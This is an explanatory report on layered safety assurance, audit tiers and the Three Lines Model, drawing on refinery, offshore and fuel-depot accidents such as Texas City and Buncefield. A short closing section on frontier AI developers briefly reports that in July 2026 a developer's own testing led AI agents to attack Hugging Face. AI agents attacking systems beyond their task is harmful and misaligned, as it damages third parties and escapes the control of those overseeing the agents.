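# Layered assurance and independent audit in hazardous industries and at frontier AI developers

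## What layered assurance is and why hazardous industries adopted it

Layered assurance is the practice of checking safety precautions at several levels, or tiers, each further from the daily work than the one below it. Assurance means gathering evidence that the precautions exist, work and will keep working. The people who run the equipment test it, specialists from elsewhere in the company review their work, and outsiders audit both groups. Refineries, chemical plants, offshore platforms, nuclear reactors and dams all use some version of this system.

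Engineers call the precautions controls, meaning devices, procedures or rules that prevent a hazard from causing harm or limit the harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes hazard from risk in its guidance on chemical accidents. It defines a hazard as a property of a substance or situation that could have undesirable consequences, and risk as the likelihood of a specific effect within a given period. A tank full of petrol is always a hazard, but the risk depends on the controls around it. A major accident hazard is a source of harm, like the petrol in that tank, whose release is rare but could kill many people.

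### Why a clean record says little

On 23 March 2005, contract workers at BP's Texas City refinery returned to their trailers after a lunch honouring their excellent injury record (Insurance Journal, 2012). Shortly afterwards, a distillation tower overfilled during start-up, an idling diesel truck ignited the vapour, and the explosions killed 15 people and injured 180. Five years later, company officials flew to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, partly to praise the crew for having had no lost-time incidents. That day, the Macondo well blew out beneath the rig and 11 people died.

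Injury rates mostly count slips, falls and vehicle accidents. These happen often enough for managers to track trends, but they have little to do with a badly calibrated level gauge or an undersized relief system. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, BP's managers tried to improve Texas City between 2002 and 2005, but they worked largely on personal safety while process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances inside the equipment, kept getting worse. An independent panel that BP set up after the explosion said, in a statement reported by CBS News, that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. The U.S. Department of Energy (2007), summarising the panel's findings for its own staff, wrote of a "false sense of confidence". The workplace safety regulator, OSHA, also relied on injury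 rates, sending its inspectors to sites where they were high. The Chemical Safety Board's report, as quoted by CBS News, found that this had reduced attention to rarer catastrophes.

Two disasters that coincided with safety celebrations show only that a site's injury rate cannot be used as a measure of its explosion risk. They do not prove that low injury rates are associated with explosions, and many sites with good injury records never have one.

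Years without a disaster are weak evidence too. Suppose one refinery has a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster each year and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The more dangerous refinery will get through ten years unharmed about 90% of the time (0.99 to the tenth power), and the safer one about 99% of the time. A manager who has seen ten quiet years has therefore learned almost nothing about which refinery he runs. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 1 in 1,000, he would need about 3,000 disaster-free years at a site that never changed. In remarks carried by ISHN's *Offshore risk management, regulatory oversight still inadequate in Gulf*, Cheryl MacKenzie, who investigated both accidents for the Chemical Safety Board, said that the technology, the workforce and the work environment all change, and that even years of zero incidents do not rule out a catastrophe tomorrow.

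So the evidence has to come from outside the accident record, most obviously from the condition of the controls. In *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked companies to put as much effort into measuring process safety as they already put into injury statistics.

### One control and four ways of checking it

At a fuel depot, a tank fills from a pipeline while operators watch its level on a gauge. If the fuel reaches a separate sensor near the top of the tank, a small logic unit shuts the inlet valve without anyone having to act. This is the automatic overfill trip.

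The accident at Texas City shows the purpose of the automatic trip. BP relied on operators to keep the tower from overfilling, but the gauge showed the liquid below nine feet and falling when it was rising towards 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm also failed to sound. Mark Kaszniak, another of the board's investigators, called procedures the least reliable safeguard and noted that modern systems cut off the flow automatically.

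The trip does nothing in normal running, though, so a broken trip looks exactly like a working one. Someone has to check it, and there are several ways to do that, which people outside the industry tend to treat as the same thing.

A test makes the control do its job. A technician simulates a high level at the sensor and watches whether the valve closes, and how fast. (How often to do this follows from a calculation of how likely the trip is to fail unnoticed.)

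An inspection checks the condition of the equipment and how people use it, for example whether the cable has corroded or whether somebody switched the trip off to finish a delivery and forgot to switch it back on.

An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria by someone who did not do the work. The auditor might compare three years of test records with the interval the depot set for itself, then check a sample against the control-room log. The auditor records any gap between the criteria and the evidence as a finding. At Texas City, an auditor could have found that nobody had documented a test method for the high-level alarm, that staff tested it in a way that went against the manufacturer's recommendations, and that supervisors had signed off equipment checks that had not been done. A technician repeating the wrong test would have learned little about the alarm,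 but an auditor comparing the test with the manual would have found the problem.

Certification is a formal statement, usually from an outside body, that a device, a person or a management system met a named standard when the body assessed it. A certificate for the model of sensor on the tank does not cover the wiring on that particular tank.

Assurance includes all of these. Khan and Verhulst, two oil and gas practitioners, write in *Sketching a robust audit and assurance management system* that an audit programme verifies individual controls, while an assurance programme ensures that all of them together are strong enough to stop a small event from growing into a disaster. "Ensures" is probably too strong, since gathering evidence about a control doesn't make it work. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's more modest description, which they also cite, has the organisation continuously look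 for weaknesses in its own controls.

### Following the trip through the tiers

In the first tier, the depot checks itself. Technicians test the trip, a supervisor reads the result, and if the valve sticks, the maintenance manager hears about it that day. Nobody knows the equipment better than these people, but they also have deliveries to receive, and taking a tank out of service to repair a valve makes their work harder.

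An instrument engineer from head office belongs to the second tier. She cares more about whether the test proves what the depot's staff think it proves than about whether the valve closed last Tuesday. She also checks whether the same valve has been sticking at the company's other depots, which the staff at this one could hardly know. Her report goes to the depot manager and to people above him, so he cannot quietly ignore it.

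Outside auditors are the third tier. They sample the depot's test records and the engineer's review, and check whether anyone repaired the faults recorded in either. Who reads their report depends on whether the company's board, a shareholder or a regulator engaged them.

Khan and Verhulst set out a similar programme, arranged by geography. Tier 1 is an audit of the site by a discipline expert or a representative the site nominates. Tier 2 is a divisional audit by a team of specialists under a technical authority, the person the company has designated to lead on the subject. Tier 3 is a shareholder or external audit by joint-venture companies, business partners or interested third parties. They want the same corporate expert to train all the Tier 1 auditors, and ideally a single Tier 2 team to audit every site, so that findings are comparable across sites. They leave six to twelve months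 between tiers so that the site can fix what the earlier audit found. Auditors report gaps and rate their risk, and the site decides how to close them.

Their Tier 1 starts one step above the technicians' own tests, which they assume are done, while the first tier described above includes both. Their Tier 3 is also a mixed group, because a joint-venture partner is outside the depot but has a financial stake in it.

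More surprisingly, they place little trust in hired outsiders. They compare relying on a third party for safety to entrusting a gym instructor with one's overall health, since the instructor wants to keep the customer. They think the system's strength lies in its internal tiers. One symptom of weak internal tiers is what they call the watermelon effect, when performance figures look green on the outside but are red underneath. They base all this on experience and give no data on whether companies that follow the scheme have fewer accidents. Both men also made their careers in or around operating companies, which may colour their view of outside auditors.

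### Lines are not tiers

Companies often number the layers of assurance differently, as "three lines of defence". Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms had adopted this approach, according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) by Protecht, a risk software vendor. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, popularised the idea in 2013 and revised it as the Three Lines Model (IIA, 2020). The current text dates from 8 July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*, 2026). It keeps the core structure, and Protecht found no material change.

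The first line is the managers and staff who deliver the product and own the risk. Specialists in the second line help, monitor and challenge them. Internal audit, the third line, gives the board an independent opinion on the whole arrangement. For the tank, the three lines are the depot, the company's process safety department, and an internal audit team that checks whether the process safety department does its job.

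The IIA's 2020 paper includes some warnings that people tend to forget when they draw the model as three boxes. The lines are roles, and one team may fill two of them. The numbers do not describe a sequence, since all the roles operate at the same time. The second line is never fully independent of management, whatever its reporting arrangements, because its advice is part of how management decides. Internal audit can also lose its independence on any activity it runs or has recently run.

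Boards need a third line because their non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they would like to hear (Schuett, 2023, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*). The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on the size of the risk.

This only helps if the auditors understand the hazard. *Three lines of defence* (Jenkins, 2018), written for the assurance company DNV, described high-hazard organisations whose internal audit teams had no competent safety auditor. In one case, the board was deeply worried about safety but unsure what to do. DNV's assessors found that the organisation was unaware of certain risks and greatly overestimated its own safety. It had adopted the three lines, and DNV attributed the problem to a weak third line. DNV sells this kind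 of independent assessment, so it has a commercial interest in the diagnosis, but the mechanism is plausible.

The tier and line numbers don't match for auditors. The IIA lists external assurance providers separately, so the outside auditor, who is the third tier, has no line number. Internal audit is the third line but belongs to the second tier because its staff work for the company.

| Who checks the trip | Tier | Line | Tier in Khan and Verhulst |
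|---|---|---|---|
| Depot technicians and supervisors | First | First | Below Tier 1 |
| Expert whom the depot nominates | First | First or second | Tier 1 |
| Company specialists from outside the depot | Second | Second | Tier 2 |
| Internal audit team | Second | Third | No separate place |
| Outside auditor | Third | None | Tier 3 |

Some companies add to the confusion by counting more than three lines. *Unpicking the three lines*, from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, gives the example of Unilever, where local audit teams are the third line and corporate audit is the fourth. Khan and Verhulst cite a scheme in which the fourth line is external audit. A fourth line may therefore be internal or external to the company.

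This many checkers need to be coordinated, which is called combined assurance. Without it, according to Schuett, the board receives reports from compliance, quality control, internal audit and external auditors, grows tired of them, and still has gaps in coverage. At the depot, three reviewers might each confirm that the test records exist while nobody asks whether the valve closes quickly enough to stop a delivery at full flow. The IIA's professional standards therefore require the head of internal audit to coordinate with the other providers and to consider relying on their work. Many companies find this hard, often because they never made clear who belonged to which line. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines*, notes that the July 2026 text puts more emphasis on coordination, including with outside auditors.

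### How operators came to carry the burden of proof

Much of this system of assurance grew out of a few accidents. In June 1974 an explosion at a chemical works at Flixborough, in the north of England, killed 28 people. Staff had removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed. Two years later a plant near Seveso, outside Milan, released a cloud containing dioxin over the neighbouring towns. The European Community responded with the Seveso Directive of 1982, which required companies holding large quantities of dangerous substances to identify their major accident hazards and show the authorities what they had done about them. A second directive in 1996 required a safety management system, including procedures for audit and review, and a third followed in 2012.

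Offshore oil changed later, after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in July 1988 and killed 167 people. The Scottish judge Lord Cullen led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. Until then, British inspectors had largely checked platforms against detailed rules. Cullen recommended that each operator submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the installation was safe enough for its stated use. He also recommended that operators regularly audit their own safety management and that the regulator review a selection of those audits. Regulations followed in 1992. Piper Alpha was still a standard case study in the industry thirty years after the disaster. The workshop behind the National Academies' *The Human Factors of Process Safety and Worker Empowerment* (2018) opened its first day with Piper Alpha and its second with Deepwater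 Horizon.

The case for moving the burden to the operator is that it knows its own platform, and a rulebook cannot foresee every platform. But the company then writes the argument for its own safety and has every reason to make it persuasive, so someone else has to check it. Not every country went as far. In its 2016 report on Macondo, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that American offshore regulation still lacked features that would put more of the burden on industry.

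### Frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Schuett observed that the people who evaluate a model during training often also build it, that they have strong incentives to release it quickly, and that developers did not seem, from public information, to have set up internal audit. The case for outside audit became practical in 2026. In July a developer's own testing led to an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and data. By then legislators were writing audit requirements into law, and some developers had accepted the idea of embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get access to systems, staff and records comparable to an employee's.

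## Operational controls on a hazardous site and how operators check them

Before technicians can test a control, someone at the site has to work out which controls matter, how reliable each one needs to be and what could stop it working. This work and the testing make up the first tier. The fuel depot with the automatic overfill trip is a useful example again, because a real depot with much the same equipment blew up in 2005.

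### Writing down what could go wrong

Sites often begin with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. Engineers and operators go through the drawings one pipe or vessel at a time and ask what would happen if the flow were too high, too low or reversed. They record each danger as a scenario, which must include at least an unwanted event and a possible cause.

The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* lists three kinds of causes for a petrol tank overflowing: equipment failures, such as a stuck gauge; human failures, such as sending the delivery to the wrong tank; and outside events, such as a change in the pipeline's flow. British industry and regulators formed the group in 2007 in response to the 2005 Buncefield explosion. The group wants the people who fill the tanks to help identify these causes, because managers and designers may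 misunderstand how they do the work.

Many sites draw the result as a bow-tie diagram. The causes are on the left, the moment when petrol leaves the tank is the knot, and the possible consequences are on the right. Engineers draw the controls as bars across the paths from cause to consequence. The bund, a wall around the tank that holds spilled fuel, is on the right. It may keep petrol out of the groundwater, but it can't stop a cloud of vapour from exploding, so it counts as a control only in the groundwater scenario.

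### Which controls count

Analysts use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate whether the controls in a scenario are enough. They give credit only to controls that qualify as protection layers, and the Process Safety Leadership Group sets three conditions for qualifying.

The layer has to detect the problem, determine what to do and act in time, all by itself. An alarm alone therefore doesn't qualify. The layer also has to include an operator who hears the alarm and a pump or valve that the operator can shut off before the petrol reaches the top of the tank.

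A protection layer also has to be independent of the initiating event (the failure that starts the scenario) and of every other layer. If a stuck gauge starts the scenario, an alarm that reads the same gauge will stay silent. If the operator and the automatic trip both close the same valve, a jammed valve stops both from working, so a simple analysis counts them as one layer.

Finally, the layer has to be auditable, so that someone can check through tests, records or drills that it still works.

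### Calculating how often the tank overflows

The main formula is short:

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × probability that layer 1 fails on demand × probability that layer 2 fails on demand

"On demand" means when the site needs the layer to work. Suppose the depot's gauge sticks during a delivery once every two years, or 0.5 times a year. An alarm with its own sensor then sounds, but the operator fails to stop the pump 1 time in 10. If that happens, the trip should close the valve, but it fails 1 time in 100. The tank therefore overflows 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 times a year, or about once in 2,000 years.

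A full analysis repeats this for every initiating event and adds up the results. To estimate how often an overflow would kill someone, analysts also multiply by the chances that the vapour ignites and that people are nearby, then compare the result with a target. The highest frequency in the Process Safety Leadership Group's table for scenarios that kill between one and 50 people is 1 in 10,000 a year, and even then the site has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The depot's overflows are five times as frequent, so it would have to show that at most one in five would kill anyone, or add another control.

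A depot cannot check this estimate directly, because that would take 2,000 years, but companies can count how often the individual parts fail. If a trip fails once in 50 years on average, a company with 50 tanks, each fitted with one, should see about ten failures in a decade. These counts are much better evidence for operators than a clean accident record.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent, and sites have often got this wrong. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) covers 15 studies that operators of British fuel depots had sent to the regulator. Many failed to show that the layers were independent, and often two layers appeared to use the same level sensor or controller. In 11 of the 15, the protection consisted of two alarms that both needed an operator to respond.

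The numbers were often poorly supported as well. Most studies put an operator's chance of failure at 0.1, a figure taken from tables in the engineering standard without evidence from their own site. One used 0.3, which Chambers and colleagues thought reasonable only if the operator had nothing else to do at the time. The same study made its calculated risk ten times lower by counting staff training and emergency procedures, neither of which is a valid factor. Only one of the studies tested how much its conclusion depended on a guess.

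Chambers and colleagues worked from documents and did not know the sites, so some of their criticisms may be unfair. They noted that, despite these errors, 11 of the studies recommended a better overfill protection system. The calculation seems more useful for finding which layer a site depends on than for establishing whether the tank will overflow every 500 years or every 2,000.

### Setting a standard for each control

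Once the analysis has shown how much the site relies on the trip, engineers write a performance standard for it. The standard states what the trip must do, how quickly, and how often it may fail. Without one, a technician who sees the valve close after four minutes cannot tell whether the trip passed.

In one of the Process Safety Leadership Group's worked examples, a petrol tank 24 metres wide fills at up to 1,100 cubic metres an hour, so the level rises about 2.4 metres an hour. The company had timed its staff in emergency exercises and allowed ten minutes to stop a delivery. The level rises 0.4 metres in that time, so the company set the final alarm that far below the level at which the tank would overfill. A faster flow leaves less time to respond. At a depot that had planned for 550 cubic metres an hour, an increase to 900 would cut a ten-minute margin to about six minutes.

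Engineers rate the reliability of automatic safety systems by safety integrity level, or SIL. A SIL 1 system fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times when needed, and a SIL 2 system between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The Process Safety Leadership Group asks for at least SIL 1 on large petrol tanks that could cause a similar explosion. If an automatic system doesn't meet the engineering standard, analysts may assume that it works at most nine times out of ten.

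### Testing the trip

The depot's figure of 1 in 100 depends on how often the trip breaks and how long it stays broken before anyone finds out. Suppose it develops a hidden fault 0.02 times a year, and technicians carry out a proof test, which is a test meant to reveal hidden faults, once a year. If the fault appears just after a test, the trip is dead for almost twelve months. If it appears just before one, the trip is dead for a few days. On average it is dead for half the interval between tests, so the share of time for which it is dead is:

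0.02 faults a year × 1 year ÷ 2 = 0.01

The gauge could stick at any moment, so the chance that it sticks while the trip is dead is also 0.01. In general, the probability of failure on demand is about λT/2, where λ is the rate of hidden failures and T is the time between tests. (The exact value is the average of 1 − e^(−λt) over the interval. The shortcut is close as long as λT is small.)

Suppose a manager saves money by testing the trip every four years. Its probability of failure rises to 0.02 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.04, and the tank overflows 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. The accident frequency has quadrupled, although the depot looks the same and the trip is still within the range for SIL 1.

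The formula is right only if the test finds every hidden fault. Suppose technicians check the electronics every year but never check whether rising petrol actually moves the sensor, and a tenth of the faults are in the part they skip. Over ten years of service, those faults add 0.002 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.01, which nearly doubles the trip's chance of failure. For this reason, the Process Safety Leadership Group wants tests to run from the sensor at the liquid surface to the closing valve wherever practicable. It accepts a simulated signal only if the site can show that nothing would stop real liquid from triggering the sensor.

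Testing can also leave the trip switched off. If one test in ten does this, and the trip stays off until the next test, its probability of failure rises to about 0.11. Testing more often hardly helps, because each test is another chance to leave it off.

| Condition of the controls | Operator fails | Trip fails | Overflows a year | One overflow in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate alarm, trip tested yearly | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
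| Yearly test misses a tenth of faults | 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.00095 | 1,000 years |
| Trip tested every four years | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 500 years |
| Alarm reads the stuck gauge | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 200 years |
| One test in ten leaves the trip off | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.0055 | 180 years |

The calculation also assumes that faults occur at random and at a steady rate, which is reasonable for corroding contacts but much less so for AI safeguards that people are trying to defeat.

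### Keeping track of bypasses

Technicians sometimes have to override a trip, for instance to calibrate the sensor, and the trip can't work during that time. Leaving an override on for less than four days a year is enough to double the trip's chance of failure if the tank is filling all year.

The Process Safety Leadership Group advises against overriding the trip while a tank is filling. If a site has to, someone should first assess the risk and decide what to do while the trip is overridden. An authorised person should sign for the override, it should have a time limit, and each shift should tell the next about it. The group rules out any override of the signal that closes the valve.

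### Indicators, and how they mislead

Managers can't read every test record, so sites condense them into indicators. Lagging indicators count things that have already gone wrong, such as spills and near misses. Leading indicators describe the condition of the controls beforehand, for example the share of trips that failed their last test, the number of overrides in place or the number of overdue repairs. A failed trip test can serve as both, since it is a lagging indicator of poor maintenance and a leading indicator of an overflow.

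Leading indicators can look good while the controls decay. *Predicting major hazard accidents in the process industry based on organizational factors* (Schmitz, Reniers and colleagues, 2021) repeats an example from an earlier paper by Vinnem, in which a site that leaves too long between inspections may have none overdue and still run an unacceptable risk. The depot that tests its trip every four years could report that it did 100% of its tests on time. A count of employees who have attended safety training doesn't measure how good the training was.

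Schmitz and colleagues therefore want companies to judge the quality of their maintenance, training and procedures before they start counting. They studied an ammonia plant owned by Schmitz's employer and showed in hindsight that this kind of information could have prevented one near-accident. They had not settled what indicator value should prompt managers to act.

The *Major Hazard Leadership Intervention Tool*, a guide from Britain's COMAH Competent Authorities for inspectors who question executives, describes good leaders as looking at overrides and repair backlogs when they visit a site. These leaders also pick safety actions marked complete at random and check whether they were done.

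### Buncefield

Buncefield was a large fuel depot north of London. On the evening of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 began to receive petrol from a pipeline. At 3:05 the next morning its gauge stuck, and the level on the control room screen stopped rising while the tank kept filling. The supervisors normally relied on the gauge's three alarms to tell them when to act, but all three depended on the same reading, so none sounded. An independent high-level switch should have sounded another alarm and closed the pipeline valves, but it didn't work either.

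Petrol began to spill from the roof vents at 5:37, and a vapour cloud grew to about 360 metres across. At 6:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet.

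The gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August, according to *Buncefield*, the official account of the underlying causes by the COMAH Competent Authority (Britain's workplace safety and environmental regulators, acting together under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations). Sometimes a supervisor freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and at other times the maintenance contractor came out. Howard (2013) points out in *The Buncefield Incident* that the gauge was working when the engineer left, so he appeared to have solved the problem. Nobody seems to have considered replacing the unit.

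The gauge on Tank 912 failed 14 times in about 100 days, a rate of about 50 a year. One of the studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed assumed five gauge failures a year, one in ten of them dangerous, and they thought even the resulting 0.5 dangerous failures a year was overly cautious. If one in ten of the failures on Tank 912 was dangerous, the rate there was five a year. With the alarms and the switch both useless, the tank should have overflowed every two or three months, and it overflowed after a little more than three. The one-in-ten share is a guess from a different site, so the close match is partly luck, but the gauge was clearly much less reliable than a typical risk analysis would have assumed.

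The switch was about 17 months old. Technicians tested it by raising a small lever, which set off the alarm circuit as a full tank would. The lever also had a lower position, which let the same model detect low levels but disabled the switch on Tank 912. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal between tests, but the manufacturer had not made this clear, and the contractor's staff, who seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, never fitted it. After a test, the lever either stayed in the disabled position or was free to drop into it, so a switch that had passed its test could still fail to detect a full tank.

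The depot's own checks missed nearly all of this. The site had an electronic log for defects, but the supervisors did not use it properly, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck. In 2004, staff knew that Tank 912's previous switch was broken but kept using the tank for about three months, and another busy petrol tank had run for at least nine months without a switch. The control screen also showed a red emergency stop button that had never been connected, and several supervisors did not know this.

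The COMAH Competent Authority believes that a few simple indicators would have alerted managers, but this would have required staff to record the faults first. An indicator based on the existing defects log would have wrongly shown that the gauge on Tank 912 was working. The company's evaluation of its contractors covered protective equipment but not whether they understood the switch.

The supervisors knew that something was wrong. They had brought an alarm clock into the control room, partly to remind them when tanks were nearly full, and one of them had asked for a second high-level switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable. They were also very busy, as the amount of fuel passing through the depot had grown fourfold since the late 1960s. They worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes 84 hours a week, but resisted the hiring of another supervisor because they would have lost overtime pay.

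According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, a court convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. The judge said the prosecution had not made cost-cutting a major part of its case. He blamed "slackness, inefficiency and a more-or-less complacent approach to matters of safety".

Total, the oil company that ran the Buncefield site from day to day, already had a manual from its head office that might have prevented the accident. Head office required each site to keep a list of safety-critical parts, but Buncefield's staff got little help with this and produced an inaccurate list. Independent auditors had also visited, but the Competent Authority found that the audits focused on whether a system existed and did not check whether anyone was using it.

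## Review by the company's own experts from outside the site

Total's manual did little good at Buncefield, where the staff had little help in following it. A company that writes standards for many sites also has to send experts to read the records and watch the work. Experts who work for the company but not for the site belong to the second tier.

### Who reviews, and who can stop work

Many companies appoint a technical authority for each engineering subject, such as pressure vessels or instruments. She approves the company's standard on that subject, and a site needs her permission to depart from it. Suppose the fuel depot is busy and wants to delay the yearly test of its overfill trip by six months. The delay would raise the trip's probability of failure from 0.01 to 0.015. She can refuse, or agree on condition that the depot limits its deliveries until the test. But she rules only on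 requests, so this check does not catch a depot that skips the test without asking.

European inspectors have shared guidance on group audit teams in *Internal Auditing Procedures* (2014), published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Team members may come from head office or from other sites, as long as they are independent of the place they audit, and some companies add an outsider for a fresh view. An auditor from a sister depot knows which shortcuts are tempting, but he may be lenient if he expects the manager he is auditing to audit his own depot next year.

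Internal audit, the third line in the Three Lines Model, also belongs to this tier and reviews the technical authorities and the group audit team.

Britain's nuclear operators go further and employ their own inspectors, known in the industry as internal regulators. These inspectors often work full-time at a power station but report to a head of nuclear assurance outside the station director's chain of command. American regulations similarly require a nuclear plant's quality assurance staff to have enough independence from cost and schedule to raise safety problems. A British nuclear site must also have a nuclear safety committee to advise on important safety proposals. If the operator rejects the committee's advice, it must notify the government regulator and give its reasons.

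Few of these reviewers can shut down a plant alone. A technical authority can hold up a modification by withholding approval. An auditor who finds a safety trip that doesn't work normally tells the site manager at once, and goes to the manager's boss if nothing happens. Many companies tell every worker to stop a job that looks unsafe, but stopping one job is much easier than shutting down a refinery. The site manager usually makes the decision to shut down, and will also have to explain the lost production.

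### What happens in a review

The Joint Research Centre recommends auditing a site more or less often depending on its hazards, its last audit results, its incident record and how closely the government already watches it. A serious incident, a poor audit result or a new manager who wants to know the state of the site can prompt an extra audit.

Gyenes (2021), in *Learning from major incidents related to process safety audits*, suggests auditing every five years, so that some of the people who took part in the last audit are still there. She worries that staff who are audited too often will resent the audits and ignore the results. But faults can recur many times between audits that far apart. At Buncefield, a tank gauge stuck 14 times in the hundred days before the explosion. An audit every five years can show whether a site records and repairs its faults, but it will usually miss the faults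 themselves.

Auditors read documents, interview staff, take measurements and watch people work. The Joint Research Centre distinguishes verification, which is checking whether the site follows the company's standards, from assessment, which is judging whether its precautions are any good. At Buncefield, verification might have found the test sheets for the high-level switch in order, but only an auditor who knew how the switch worked would have asked about the missing padlock, which the switch needed to work reliably.

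The auditor's technical knowledge matters more than the size of the sample. Suppose a company has 50 tanks with the same kind of switch, and five of the switches have no padlock. An auditor who checks five tanks at random has a 58% chance of finding none of them, and one who checks 20 still has a 7% chance. But if the technicians have misunderstood the padlock everywhere and all 50 switches lack one, checking a single tank is enough to reveal the problem, provided the auditor knows what the padlock is for.

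Auditors usually rate each finding, often as high, medium or low, and the rating determines how quickly the site has to act and how senior a manager hears about it. The rating depends on whether the auditor considers only the breach of procedure or also its effect on the risk of an overflow. If technicians sometimes forget to switch the trip back on after a test, that might look like a minor lapse, but by the earlier calculation, forgetting after one test in ten raises the frequency of overflows from one in 2,000 years to one in about 180.

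### Degrees of independence

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, requires a functional safety assessment, which is an evidence-based judgement of whether a system provides the safety expected of it. The assessor must at least be a person who took no part in the work. The next level of independence is a separate department, and the highest is an organisation with its own management and resources.

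For design work, the grade rises with the safety integrity level (SIL) the system has to meet. For other stages, such as the risk analysis and the operation of the system, it rises with the harm a failure could cause. At the middle levels, the company should choose the higher grade if it has little experience with similar designs, or if the design or technology is complex or new.

| SIL, for design work | Possible harm, for other stages | Familiar, simple system | New or complex system |
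|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor injury | Independent person | Independent person |
| 2 | One death or serious permanent injuries | Independent person | Independent department |
| 3 | Several deaths | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| 4 | Very many deaths | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

If the depot's trip has to meet SIL 1, an independent person can assess its design. But an overflow could kill several people, so at least a separate department should assess the risk analysis and how the depot operates the trip.

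A fuel depot would normally follow IEC 61511, the looser version for the process industry. It mainly requires the assessment team to include at least one senior, competent person from outside the design team or, once the system is running, someone who doesn't operate or maintain it.

Neither standard always requires an assessor from another company. Under IEC 61508, a company's own specialists can count as an independent organisation if their management and resources are separate enough. The grades of independence show how far the assessor is from the work, but they give little information about who decides on the assessor's promotion.

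### Texas City before the explosion

Reviewers repeatedly found safety problems at BP's Texas City refinery before the explosion of March 2005. According to Gyenes, internal studies raised serious concerns after more than 80 releases of flammable hydrocarbons in 2000 and 2001, and BP's management knew about them. Audits and studies between 2002 and 2004 found that people at the refinery didn't understand process safety well enough and had no early warning system for it. External audits in 2003 and 2004 criticised how the refinery investigated incidents.

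The blowdown drum that overflowed in 2005 had been involved in eight serious incidents since 1994. When engineers updated the unit's hazard and operability study in 2003, they failed to address earlier incidents that could have become catastrophes. A few months before the explosion, an internal report warned that safety was not a priority and that people might die within 12 to 18 months.

These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they probably did at the time. Large refineries generate many critical reports, and most refineries don't have an explosion the following year. But several reviewers had found much the same weakness, and BP had not fixed it.

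The fullest account of why comes from the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. BP set it up after the U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged it to. The 11 members included a retired admiral who had directed the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and a union official who monitored refinery safety. They visited BP's five American refineries, interviewed staff, surveyed the workforce and commissioned technical reviews from consultants. Their brief barred them from investigating the explosion itself, so they described how BP managed all five refineries, mostly as they found them in 2006.

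The findings led to so few repairs partly because of money. Merritt (2007), who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, told Congress that BP's own safety auditors had found a "checkbook mentality" at Texas City in 2003. The refinery spent the money it had but did not raise its budget to match the risks it had identified.

The investigators disagreed about how deliberate this was. The Chemical Safety Board blamed cost-cutting, production pressure and a failure to invest. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported that the panel had found no evidence of BP intentionally skimping on safety. The panel actually said it didn't have enough information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money, but it did conclude that BP had not always provided the resources that good process safety required.

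The Baker Panel found the same problems in one audit after another, especially overdue inspections and tests of equipment, which suggested that BP was not correcting the underlying causes. For example, a refinery with too few inspectors can clear its overdue inspections with a month of overtime, but it will have a new backlog by the next audit.

BP's refinery managers had wide freedom to decide what to fix, but the company had never clearly told them what it expected on process safety. They also changed jobs often, and a manager who expects to leave soon has little reason to spend this year's budget on a pipe that may last another ten years.

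Each refinery reported to the level above, which combined the figures, so the data that reached the head of the refining and marketing business no longer showed individual refineries. If four of five refineries of equal size each have 2% of their inspections overdue and the fifth has 30%, the average is 7.6%, which looks like a mild problem everywhere instead of a serious one at a single site.

This doesn't fully excuse BP's leaders. Between 1999 and 2005, a committee of BP's board received annual reports that described safety and equipment risks and what managers proposed to do about them. The panel also thought BP could have learned about many of the weaknesses from accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000.

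### Where safety experts should report

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, thinks BP's decentralised organisation contributed to its failure to see major risks. Suppose an engineer at a refinery finds a badly corroded pipe. She tells the maintenance manager, who tells the refinery manager, who tells a regional executive. All three have production targets, and any of them can decide the pipe is less urgent than she thinks, so the chief executive may never hear about it.

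Hopkins wants technical experts to have their own central reporting line instead. The engineer would report to a more senior engineer, and so on up to someone who can take the matter directly to the chief executive. Managers could still disagree with her, but they couldn't suppress her warning. Her promotion would also no longer depend on the person whose plans she had objected to.

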